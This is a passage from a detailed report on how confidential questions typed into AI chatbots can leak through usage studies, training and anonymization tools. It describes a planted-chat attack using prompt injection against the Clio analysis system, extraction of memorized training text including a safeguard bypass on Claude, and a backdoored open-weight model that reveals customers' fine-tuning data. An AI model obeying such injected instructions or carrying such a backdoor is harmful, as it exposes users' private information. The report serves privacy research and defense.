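If the device maker's lawyer used a personal account, the first step might turn the question into "advise on when a listed company must disclose a supplier's misconduct". The chat might then end up with hundreds of others in a group called something like "explain corporate disclosure rules". Nothing about sterilization or the finance chief would remain. The studies leave out Anthropic's business and developer customers, so a firm's account would contribute nothing.

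The designers counted information as private if it could identify a person or a small organization, such as a business with 15 employees. In a check of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. But they offered no formal guarantee, because it is hard to prove anything about free text written by a model. They relied instead on several safeguards in a row, each of which depends on a model following instructions.

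Anthropic also runs another version of the system for safety work. A small number of authorized staff can link that version's results to individual accounts, according to *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*.

In August 2026 Anthropic went further by releasing results to outsiders. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR had each written questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only a description of each group of conversations and its size, which Anthropic also published. Stanford's team found that people were most likely to bring consequential tasks to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial matters. So the conversations in these groups probably include some hypotheticals.

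### Planting conversations

Clio's third step drops any group with fewer than a fixed number of chats, and an attacker can plant chats to bring a group just below that number. Annamalai and colleagues built such an attack and tested it on a copy of the system that they ran themselves. The attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker plants dozens of chats that resemble the one the person probably had, so that the software puts them all in one group. The copy required 50 chats, so the researchers planted 49. The system published a description of the group if the target's chat joined it, and dropped the group otherwise.

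The planted chats also carried hidden instructions for the describing model to include the target's details, a technique called *prompt injection*. Each trial mixed one of 100 invented medical chats into 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker answered only when a description seemed to match the target.

| Models running the copy | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Named diseases that were right |
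|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

A model that guessed from the age, sex and symptom alone was right 22% of the time, so the attack added a great deal of certainty. The 65% highlighted in the abstract comes from Qwen models, but Anthropic's system runs on Claude. The success rate falls quickly as the collection grows. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the copy used Claude, the attack succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The few answers the attack gave were still always right.

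The attack extracted a disease from 163 descriptions, and the model that grades descriptions for privacy rated none of them as a violation. More than half received the top grade, on the grounds that age and sex are common information and the descriptions named nobody. Professionals make the same mistake with hypotheticals, because the attacker needed only to recognize someone they already knew.

A similar attack might work on a company. In another test, the invented chats asked for an app and included a company's name and secret access key. An attacker who knew the name and the type of app obtained the key in 56 of 100 cases. Annamalai and colleagues did not test a confidential fact like the falsified records. To learn such a fact, their attacker would have to suspect what the lawyer had asked about, as a litigant or short seller might.

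The experiment also put the target's chat into every collection, whereas a real study uses a sample. If a provider samples one conversation in 1,000, the target's chat has a 0.1% chance of being in the study, and the attacker must plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into it. At the 2% success rate, the attack would then work about once in 50,000 attempts.

#### Anthropic's audit

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing. They report that the company commented on how practical it was, acknowledged the risk, and described defenses it was exploring, such as better filters for sensitive content and tighter access to the system.

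Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of the August release. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to identify users from the published descriptions. The laboratory identified no users, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive phrases. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since the link did not point to any person or organization, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

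The company lists linking a recognizable business to its unannounced plans among the harms to guard against. It also accepts that an attacker can do damage without narrowing a group to one person, and that the safe group size depends on how sensitive the subject is. By that standard, two candidates for the falsified records would be far too few.

Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant chats, but that doing so would be far too difficult for what it would yield. Anthropic publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to be included in the sample and pass a human review of every description.

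Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit never tested this attack. Outside researchers know how their own study works, and they or their acquaintances could plant chats for it. Annamalai and colleagues add that malicious users already have very large numbers of conversations with Claude, and that an audit is more useful when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most likely one.

Both sides have a point, because they tested different attackers. The audit is better evidence about attackers who only read the published descriptions, since it used real ones, though it was one team's work over two weeks. It offers no evidence about planted chats, but the sampling arithmetic suggests that they are a remote threat for most clients. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers behind the attack, works at Google, which competes with Anthropic and has developed a rival system.

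Annamalai and colleagues argue that the systems OpenAI, Microsoft and Google use for similar studies are also vulnerable to planted chats, but did not test those systems. OpenAI's system sorts conversations under labels fixed in advance and publishes only totals that cover at least 100 users. These labels cannot contain a secret from a chat, so an attacker could extract much less.

### A formal guarantee and its price

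Google's rival system, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), replaces Clio's instructions with differential privacy. Like Clio, it starts by grouping similar conversations, but it adds noise when choosing the center of each group. It also adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that look too small. For each conversation sampled from the remaining groups, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model then writes each group's description from its most frequent keywords alone, without access to the conversations or summaries of them.

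An instruction hidden in a planted chat therefore cannot reach the model that writes the description. It can only influence which keywords the first model picks. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a version of Urania whose keywords were the names of the diseases, the most favorable choice for an attacker. In this test, every disease the attack named on Clio was correct. On Urania with ε at 25, between 15% and 51% were correct, depending on the models. With ε at 50, between 58% and 100% were correct. Both values of ε are much larger than anyone would normally use, and the results show that the guarantee provides little protection when ε is large.

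The noise makes the summaries less complete. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and measured what share of the topics found by a simplified, unprotected copy of Clio it also found:

| Setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | none | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
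| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. The researchers could not tell which topics had disappeared, but small ones are the most likely, and these would include professional questions. A model that compared the two systems' descriptions rated Urania's better 62% to 70% of the time, but both sets averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately.

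Even the "high privacy" setting guarantees less than its name suggests. Its total ε is 5, including 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list. In the worst case the proof allows, the release could multiply a reader's odds that a question is in the data by e⁵, or about 148, so a reader who was 1% sure could end up 60% sure. The actual leak is probably much smaller, but the evidence for that comes from experiments, as it does with Clio.

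A much larger collection can give useful results even under a strict limit. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The total ε for everything published was at most 0.04, yet the study produced about 800 groups, with titles such as "Refining Room and Floor Plan Layouts". Random sampling also protected privacy, because any given conversation was probably not in the study. The results were less detailed, however, because the study dropped groups with fewer than 50 conversations and the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests.

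*SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict privacy guarantees, including an improved version of Urania. Developers can also apply differential privacy when they train a model on users' conversations.

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, but a professional may have many about the same client, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to their number. At the Gemini study's setting, 20 conversations raise the effective ε from 0.04 to 0.8, and 100 raise it to 4. In the worst case, a release could then multiply the odds that the lawyer had been asking about the device maker by about 2 after 20 conversations and by 55 after 100. Liu and colleagues name protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem. The guarantee also covers only what the provider publishes, not the conversations it still holds.

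## What models trained on queries can give away

A provider may train its next model on conversations it never publishes, and anyone who uses that model might then be able to read them. Deleting a conversation afterwards may not help. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that a developer can keep using a chat it no longer stores, through models already trained on that chat. US regulators have made three companies delete algorithms along with the personal data used to build them, but as of 2025 they had taken no privacy action against a major developer of language models.

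### Whose conversations providers train on

The terms differ by type of account, as OpenAI's do. King and colleagues at Stanford found the same split at six US companies after reading 28 of their policies and help pages, most as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and they typically left out enterprise customers' data.

| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default | What it said about personal details in them |
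|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently, going by a notice in its chatbot | No commitment to remove them |
| Anthropic | Yes, since a 2025 change | May de-identify data, and trains its models not to repeat personal data |
| Google | Yes | Asks users not to enter confidential information |
| Meta | Yes | No commitment to remove them |
| Microsoft | Yes | Removes names, phone numbers, addresses, account identifiers and sensitive data |
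| OpenAI | Yes | May de-identify data |

These findings come from legal documents, which mostly say that a company "may" train on chats. King and colleagues assumed that a company does so unless it stated otherwise, but a company can reserve a right without using it. The paper's prose and tables are also inconsistent in places, for example on whether Google offers a clear way to opt out. The current terms are a better guide for anyone choosing a tool today.

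Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. It now describes training as the user's choice, but King and colleagues count it as the default because the setting is on unless the user turns it off. Anthropic keeps the text for 30 days if the setting is off and for five years if it is on. A lawyer who turns it off therefore also leaves much less text for a hacker or litigant to obtain.

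None of the filtering in the table would change the device maker's question, because it contains no name, address or account number. "Sensitive data" usually means facts about people, such as their health or religion, which doesn't cover falsified sterilization records. King and colleagues add that removing identifiers doesn't solve the problem even for individuals, because models can infer the missing details from the rest of the conversation. They also read some companies' terms as allowing training on uploaded files, so a carefully worded question may go into the training data along with the inspection report the lawyer attached.

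### How training text can come back out

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, roughly a word, in a text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model slightly to make the correct token more probable. *Memorization* occurs when these adjustments leave the model able to reproduce or confirm a particular item.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract text from a language model's training data. They generated 600,000 passages with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked 1,800 to which the model seemed to assign unusually high probability, and found that 604 were copied from its training data. One gave a real person's name, phone number and address. Some of the copied strings had appeared in only one training document.

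Two years later Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same to ChatGPT, whose extra training as a polite assistant had seemed to prevent it. They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began to print other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 such passages with about $200 of queries. OpenAI blocked the trick, but the result suggests that teaching a model good behavior hides memorized text without erasing it.

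Newer models also memorize training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, and extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. They recovered only a few percent of the book from GPT-4.1, so companies' defenses or training data differ a great deal.

Harry Potter is a poor stand-in for a lawyer's question because it is copied and quoted all over the internet, and models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization also grows with model size and with the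 length of the prompt an attacker can supply.

#### Confirming a guess

Someone who already suspects a fact doesn't need the model to recite it. A *membership test* checks whether a text was in the training data by measuring how probable the model finds it, compared with similar texts or with a model that never saw it. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues measured this by writing a secret in every form it could take and ranking the forms by how probable the model finds each one:

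exposure = log₂(N) − log₂(rank)

Here N is the number of possible forms. Suppose an attacker writes "the company with the falsified sterilization records is ___" and fills the blank with each of the 4,000 listed companies. If the model ranks the true company first, its exposure is 12 bits, enough to single it out. If the model ranks it 2,000th, its exposure is one bit, about what chance would give.

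But a high rank wouldn't prove that anyone had typed the secret. A model might rank a company first because old news stories described its trouble with a supplier. The test is also hard to run on a hosted chatbot, because users can rarely see the probability the model assigns to text they supply.

Membership tests work poorly on single texts even under better conditions. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models with and without particular texts, which is about the most favorable setup an attacker could have. In realistic settings, their attack ranked a random training text above a random outside text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their models had at most about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may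 not hold for the largest models.

Testing whether a model was trained on any of a person's texts works better than testing for a single text, because the person may have contributed many. The attack in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) needed only a few samples of the person's writing, which did not have to come from the training data. On some datasets it was almost always right about whether the person's texts had been used. It worked best on people who had contributed a lot or whose writing was distinctive. The models had been *fine-tuned*, or trained further on a smaller collection of texts, and capping each person's share of that collection weakened the attack. An attacker with a lawyer's blog posts could use this method to find out whether the lawyer's texts were in the data, but would learn only that, and nothing about the client.

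#### Joining scattered hints

A model can also learn a fact that no training text states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models only on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, called City 50337. A model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and use that to answer other questions about the city. This is the mosaic effect inside a model, and filtering each text separately would not prevent it. The researchers found that models made such inferences unreliably, especially when the models were smaller or the facts were complicated.

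Their setup also made the task much easier for the model, because every text used the same label for the hidden city. Hypotheticals have no such shared label. One lawyer writes "a mid-sized device maker", another "a listed manufacturer" and a third "my client", and nothing in the training data identifies these as the same company.

### A question that a model saw once

The device maker's question, typed once into a consumer account, would probably leave no trace that a stranger could use, partly because a model can store very little of most texts it trains on. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens could store an average of 0.18 bits per token, or about nine bits for a question of 50 tokens. Reproducing the question word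 for word would take perhaps a hundred bits. Models do store some texts completely and most hardly at all, but the ones they store completely are mostly those repeated in the training data.

Developers also often train a chatbot to predict only its own side of a conversation. The lawyer's words then serve as context, and the model isn't trained to produce them. But the chatbot's answer may still repeat the facts ("since the plant falsified its records, the company should..."). Providers rarely disclose whether they train this way.

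Even if the model did reproduce the lawyer's question, an attacker couldn't tell the leak from a plausible story. If the attacker typed "A mid-sized listed medical-device maker sterilizes its products at an outside plant", the model might continue with a new finance chief and falsified records, but it could easily invent those details. The reproduced question would not include the company's name, because the lawyer never typed it.

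The risk is higher when many people ask about the same unusual fact. Suppose the plant serves three device makers, and their lawyers, auditors and bankers ask the same chatbot a total of 300 questions about the falsified records. The questions are all worded differently, so they would influence the next model less than 300 copies of one question would. Still, that model might treat falsified records as a common problem at sterilization plants. It could then mention the problem to an investor who asks what might go wrong at device makers, and the investor would learn the confidential fact but not which company it concerns.

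A provider usually needs months to train and release a model, which protects this client because a listed company with falsified records would normally have told the market by then. The risk from training is much more serious for people who hold trade secrets or unpublished scientific results, which can stay sensitive for years.

### Models trained on a firm's own files

A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents loses most of these protections. The collection is small, training usually goes through it several times, and the documents contain clients' names. If a client's name appears in 300 of the firm's memos and training makes three passes, the name comes up at least 900 times. The people who can query the model work at the firm, and some may be barred from that client's matter because they act for a competitor.

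The maker of the underlying model may also be a threat. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Zhang and colleagues showed that someone who publishes an open-weight model can first train it to reveal, when given a secret instruction, the questions in any data a customer later trains it on. In their more realistic tests, they recovered up to 76% of 5,000 questions word for word. The attacker has to be able to query the customer's finished model, so a firm that keeps the model on its own network is much safer than one that makes it available through a public website.

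The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, covers "self-learning" tools, which learn from what their users enter. The ethics committee reasoned that such a tool's answers could disclose one client's information to somebody else, even if only lawyers at the same firm use it. The opinion therefore requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information relating to the representation into one. The lawyer must explain what information will go in, how others might use it against the client, and what the client gains, so a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

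Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* quotes the committee's concession that "the risks may change in ways that would alter our conclusion". Florida's bar had already gone further in one respect, recommending consent before a lawyer discloses confidential information to any third-party AI program, whether or not the program learns from it.

The committee's concern seems well placed for fine-tuned tools but overstated for a single question to a large public model, judging by the evidence on repetition. Still, the safe reading is that even a hypothetical needs consent unless it satisfies comment 4. A business contract that forbids training removes the committee's specific objection, but the provider still receives the text.

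### Training with a privacy limit

Developers can limit in advance how much a model learns from any one text by applying differential privacy, defined earlier for published statistics, to the training itself. The usual method changes each training step:

1. For each text in the batch, the software calculates how the text would adjust the model.
2. It scales down any adjustment larger than a fixed size, so that no text can have an outsized effect.
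3. It adds the adjustments together and adds random noise large enough to hide any one of them.
4. It applies the noisy total to the model.

Every training step loses some privacy, and the developer keeps a running total of the loss, ε. As with published statistics, an attacker who studies the trained model can raise the odds that a text was in the data by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 2, that factor is about 7.4, so a suspicion of 1% can rise to about 7%. The limit protects less against someone who already has good reason to suspect, since the same factor can raise a suspicion of 50% to 88%.

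Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is the best-known model trained this way from the start. It has a billion parameters, and Google reports an ε of 2 with a δ of about one in ten billion. Google's researchers prompted it with the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and detected no memorized continuations. But it performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

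The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, which is more than enough for a single question. A pasted transcript of 9,539 tokens, the average length of the earnings calls that Wu and colleagues studied, would spread over ten sequences, so the combined ε could reach 20 and e^ε about 485 million. Separate chats about one client weaken the guarantee further, as they do with Urania. To protect professionals, a developer would have to set the limit for each user or firm, which requires much more noise.

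VaultGemma shows that the method works at a modest scale. Google trained it mostly on web pages, code and similar documents rather than private conversations, so it doesn't show that anyone has applied the method to chats. The guarantee also doesn't cover a fact that many people mention, like the plant's falsified records in 300 questions, because the model could still learn it if any one question were removed.

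### The disputed enzyme discovery

A public dispute in autumn 2026 was about whether a model had learned a secret from the people who typed it in. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent found a repeating pattern beside such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled the repeats that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

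Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognized it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), his team had studied the same enzymes for four years, privately called them "jumbotrons", and had published nothing about them. The team had also regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), which carries an interview Mestre gave to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, adds that extensions gave Claude access to the team's Google Drive project files and Slack messages.

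Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. In the interview that Sabah published, he could not say whether Claude had found the system by its own reasoning or whether his team's work had partly steered it, a question raised in Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*. He added that even if Claude had found the system without help from his team's work, he would call the result AI-assisted science, not a fully autonomous discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he has stopped using Claude.

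Anthropic answered that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team cannot see them. Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed training on chats since 2025 unless the user refuses, but its answer is consistent with those terms if it had not yet used that permission, or had not used it for the model in question. The reports don't mention what kind of account the Copenhagen team had. A business account would have excluded the team's chats from training by default.

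#### Telling a leak from a coincidence

Mestre's strongest point is how closely the results match. In the interview in Sabah, he said that they involve the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins. But anyone who finds this system will find the same genes, because they are in the viruses' DNA. A match is informative only if it includes something the agents could not have learned from the DNA.

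Better evidence is possible, though Anthropic holds most of it:

| Evidence | Would suggest a leak | Would suggest independent discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | It contains the team's notes or distinctive phrases from them | A thorough search finds neither |
| Dates | The team shared its findings before Anthropic finished collecting the training data | The team shared them only afterwards |
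| The agents' reports | They include the team's private names, mistakes or laboratory results | They include only what the DNA shows |
| The same search by a model that cannot have seen the notes | It rarely finds the system | It finds the system about as often |

The dates probably won't clear Anthropic, since Mestre's team knew of the repeats more than a year before the announcement. The company's case is slightly stronger because it calls the system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases", instead of using the team's private name. But a model that had learned from the team's notes could still have produced a different name, or Anthropic's scientists could have chosen their own.

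Repeating the search would be the most useful test, and outsiders could run it if Anthropic released the prompt and the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the original search used 215.6 million tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, one repeat would cost about $2,200 and twenty about $43,000. If another company's model found the system in ten of twenty searches and Claude found it in twelve, nobody would need a leak to explain the discovery. If the other model never found it, a leak would be more plausible, but Claude might also just be better at biology. Comparing Claude with an earlier version, trained before the team shared anything, would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

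On the public evidence, independent discovery looks likelier than a leak. The enzyme was already known, as Anthropic says. Mestre describes the task as narrow and the data as already processed by experts, which would have made the pattern easier to find, though it also makes the discovery less impressive. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us know about these systems", so the Copenhagen team was not the only possible source. If the system was widely known among specialists, Claude may also have picked up hints from published work.

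Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked its denial, so it remains in doubt. The denial's term "transcripts" also might not include material derived from them, such as summaries or practice examples that a model wrote after reading real chats. A fuller statement could clear this up. According to Sabah, Mestre has asked for changes that would make such disputes easier to settle. He wants explicit consent in place of unclear defaults, a clean separation between what a model reads while working and what it trains on, and a way to audit which connected services an AI agent can open.

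Researchers can also test for leaks by putting a random nine-digit number in their notes, always after the same odd phrase, and later asking new models to complete the phrase. A model that wasn't trained on the notes would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the number, so a correct answer would almost certainly mean the notes had leaked. A wrong answer would be weak evidence that they hadn't, because models usually don't memorize a number that appears only once or twice in their training data.

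## Rewriting a question so that it reveals less

Users control the wording of their questions, but not who reads a provider's logs or what its next model learns. They can delete a detail, make it more general, or replace it with a false one that should lead to the same answer. They can also leave out the case and ask only about the rule.

### The device maker's question at four levels

The counts below use the same invented shares as before. The last column assumes the reader knows the lawyer's firm, which acts for 40 listed companies, three of them device makers.

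| Level | The question | k for a stranger | k for a reader who knows the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mid-sized listed medical-device maker sterilizes its products at an outside plant and replaced its finance chief this quarter. It has learned that the plant falsified records. Must it tell the market before it reports its results? | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The same, without the finance chief | 20 | 1.3 |
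| 3 | A listed medical-device maker has learned that a supplier falsified records. Must it tell the market before it reports its results? | 120 | 3 |
| 4 | When must a listed company disclose misconduct by a supplier? | 4,000 | 40 |

The 1.3 is an average, because the client certainly fits level 2 and each of the firm's other two device makers has a one in six chance of fitting too.

Deleting the mention of the finance chief protects the client from a stranger but hardly at all from a reader who knows the firm. Only levels 3 and 4 give much protection against that reader.

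The lawyer therefore has to decide which details the answer needs.

| Detail | Use to the answer | Use to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Essential, because the duty falls on listed companies | Sets the pool at 4,000 |
| Makes medical devices | Matters if the lawyer also wants to know about recalls or safety reports | Leaves 3% |
| Mid-sized | Little, since what counts is how big the problem is for this company | Leaves a third |
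| Outside sterilization plant | Matters only as "a supplier" | Leaves half |
| New finance chief | None, unless the question is who can sign the accounts | Leaves 5% |
| Falsified records | Essential | None, until the plant's problem becomes public |

The finance chief is the second most revealing detail in the original question and the least useful for answering it. The question also omits facts that a good answer depends on, including where the company is listed, how many of its products go through the plant, and whether anyone has been hurt. The listing matters because a company listed in the EU must normally publish inside information as soon as possible, while US securities law often lets a company wait for its next regular report.

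A rewritten question can include those facts and still be harder to trace:

> A US-listed company has learned that a supplier handling about a third of its products falsified safety records. It knows of no injuries. Must it tell the market before it reports its results?

A stranger can't look up how much of a company's output passes through one supplier, so k stays far higher than at level 1. But the plant's own staff could, and anyone who identifies the company learns more than they would have from the original.

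The lawyer can also stay at level 4 and ask which facts would change the answer. The model can then set out the rule with its exceptions, and the lawyer can apply it to the client in private. This works for a lawyer who knows the field well enough to apply the rule alone. It fails when the lawyer follows up on only one exception, because that choice shows which one applies.

### False but equivalent details

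The lawyer could also replace the device maker with a toymaker whose outside laboratory falsified safety tests. The disclosure question stays much the same, and a reader who takes it literally will search among toymakers and miss the client. A reader who knows that the firm has no toymakers as clients may suspect a disguise and go back to the 40 companies on the firm's list.

False details can also mislead the asker. If the question falsely describes a company as a toymaker and the answer discusses recalls, it will describe the rules for toys. False details can harm an outsider too. If they happen to fit one real toymaker, someone reading the question may conclude that that company's tests are fake.

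*Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PriCon, a system that automates this kind of replacement. A small model on the user's own computer disguises a problem, a stronger hosted model solves the disguised version, and the small model translates the solution back. In the researchers' example, a health authority must divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Hiding the hospitals' names and the quantities doesn't help much, because the request itself suggests an emergency.

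PriCon first restates the problem as plain mathematics and then gives it a new story, such as dividing computer chips among computing jobs. It can also turn the problem into a search for the shortest route through a network, which hides the fact that anything is being divided. Each step of the route stands for one hospital, and the link chosen at that step stands for the number of units the hospital gets. The shortest route then gives the best division of supplies.

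The researchers tried this on 100 tasks and had the hosted model guess what the user was really doing. When software had removed only the sensitive values, the model's first guess was right 93% to 99% of the time. After the full disguise, its first guess was never right, and the solutions were as good as if the user had asked directly. The disguise used roughly four to five times as much model text as a direct question. One of the three "local" models was GPT-4o-mini, which users can't run on their own computers.

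A banker could use this method to find the cheapest way to finance a secret bid, because the answer is a calculation. Wang and colleagues say PriCon is less suited to questions whose answers are tied to the subject, such as the effects of a particular medicine. Lawyers and doctors ask many questions like that, so the device maker's lawyer mostly could not use the method.

### Software that finds and rewrites revealing passages

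The simplest tools look for names. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, uses fixed patterns and a trained model to find names, dates and numbers, then replaces each one with a label such as "person". Like the masking tool that Wen and Li tested, it does not change revealing phrases that contain none of these items.

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses two models to anonymize text. One model tries to infer personal attributes such as age, job and location from the text. The second uses those guesses to rewrite the passages that led to them. These two steps repeat until the first model can infer nothing more, up to a set number of rounds.

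The researchers tested this method of repeated guessing and rewriting on the comments of 426 Reddit users, with GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial masking tool from Microsoft had processed them. It inferred 45.3% correctly after three rounds of the method and 41.6% after five.

A model that rewrote the text five times without seeing any guesses protected it less than two rounds of rewriting with guesses did. The method was much better at hiding specific facts than broad ones. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city 1.3% of the time and the right country 46.1% of the time. That suits a professional's question, because knowing the country leaves many more candidates than knowing the city.

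Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, extended the idea in May 2026 with a system called AURA. Staab's tool checks eight fixed attributes, all of them facts about a person, such as income and place of birth. None of the eight would cover a company's sterilization arrangements. AURA works in these steps:

1. A model with web search reads the text and adds to the list whatever else might identify this particular subject.
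2. The guess-and-rewrite loop runs on the longer list. AURA compares the result with the original, treats every passage that changed as risky, and blanks it out.
3. A model writes several possible replacements for the blanks and leaves the rest of the text alone.
4. Other models check each version for what it still reveals and what it has lost, and AURA picks the most private one.

The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, all of which an earlier attack had traced to a person or a small group. Three AI models with web search then tried to trace the rewritten versions. The ranges in this table run from the least to the most successful attacker.

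| Treatment | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One detailed instruction to a model | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One short instruction to a model | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The one-instruction treatments resemble what many professionals would do, which is paste a case into a model and ask it to anonymize the text. The detailed instruction, which explained what to change and what to preserve, did much worse than the short one, apparently because the model preserved too much.

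AURA's advantage in privacy came mainly from its longer list of attributes. When the researchers limited it to the same eight attributes and the same underlying model as Staab's method, attackers identified 8 to 14 interviews, about as many as with Staab's. A lawyer can apply this without software by listing everything unusual about the client before deciding what to delete.

Because the researchers picked interviews they knew to be identifiable, these numbers are useful for comparing methods but don't show much about how often an ordinary text would lead to a name. For "information kept", the researchers listed facts about each interviewee's background and about what the person said, then measured how many combinations of the two a model could still recover. This is a good measure of the text's value to a social scientist, but it doesn't measure the quality of an answer. A question could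 lose a quarter of its facts without harm if the lost facts include the finance chief, but become useless if they include the country.

### Adding random noise

Unlike these tools, differentially private rewriting comes with a mathematical guarantee. A language model suggests replacements for each word, and the software picks one with some randomness, so that no output reveals much about which word the writer used. The replacements make the text harder to read.

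The results read so badly because even the best replacement word may have little chance of being chosen. In the usual method, it can be at most e^(ε/2) times as likely to be chosen as the worst, or about 148 times with ε at 10. If the model is choosing among 50,000 words, the best one could have as little as a 0.3% chance of selection, even with the maximum advantage over all the others.

Li and colleagues included a tool of this type, DP-MLM, in their comparison. With ε at 10, the attackers identified nobody, but none of the measured information survived. With ε at 140, 59.3% of the information survived, but the attackers identified 4 to 10 of the 53 people. At that setting, the guarantee offers practically no protection, since e¹⁴⁰ is a number with 61 digits. These values of ε apply to each word separately, so a 37-word question with ε at 10 has a total ε of 370.

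A compromise is to add noise only where it is needed. *Prϵϵmpt*, a system that Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Prϵϵmpt*, describe, runs on the user's own computer and treats names differently from quantities. It encrypts names and account numbers so that each becomes another plausible name or number, and decrypts them when they come back in the answer. It gives quantities such as ages and salaries a random nudge. For a true value x, the chance that it sends the value i instead is proportional to

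e^(−ε|x − i|/2)

so nearby values are much likelier than distant ones. Suppose the lawyer writes that the plant handles 33% of the company's products and ε is 0.5. The hosted model would receive a figure between 28% and 38% about three times out of four, which is close enough for most questions about disclosure.

The researchers found that translations of encrypted text were nearly as good as translations of the original. Answers to questions that required looking up facts in a document were 100% correct, compared with 71% when the researchers encrypted the names into random strings that no longer looked like names. Noise had a larger effect on calculations from financial reports. The typical answer was off by 2.4% with ε at 2 and by 40% with ε at 0.1.

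The system keeps no record of earlier questions, so it draws new noise every time. If the lawyer sends the 33% figure in ten separate questions, a reader can average the ten noisy values and get close to the true figure. A bigger limitation for hypotheticals, which usually contain no names, is that the system doesn't handle clues in the surrounding text, a problem the researchers left for future work.

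*Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) applies the mathematical limit only to passages that a trained model marks as private and leaves the rest unchanged. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the model marks them. The same researchers found that untrained local models, even with detailed instructions, either removed harmless text or left private passages exposed.

### What happens to the answer

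Removing details from a question can make a hosted model's answers worse, because the model can't use facts it never received. Several teams have measured how much worse the answers get and whether a local model can make up the difference.

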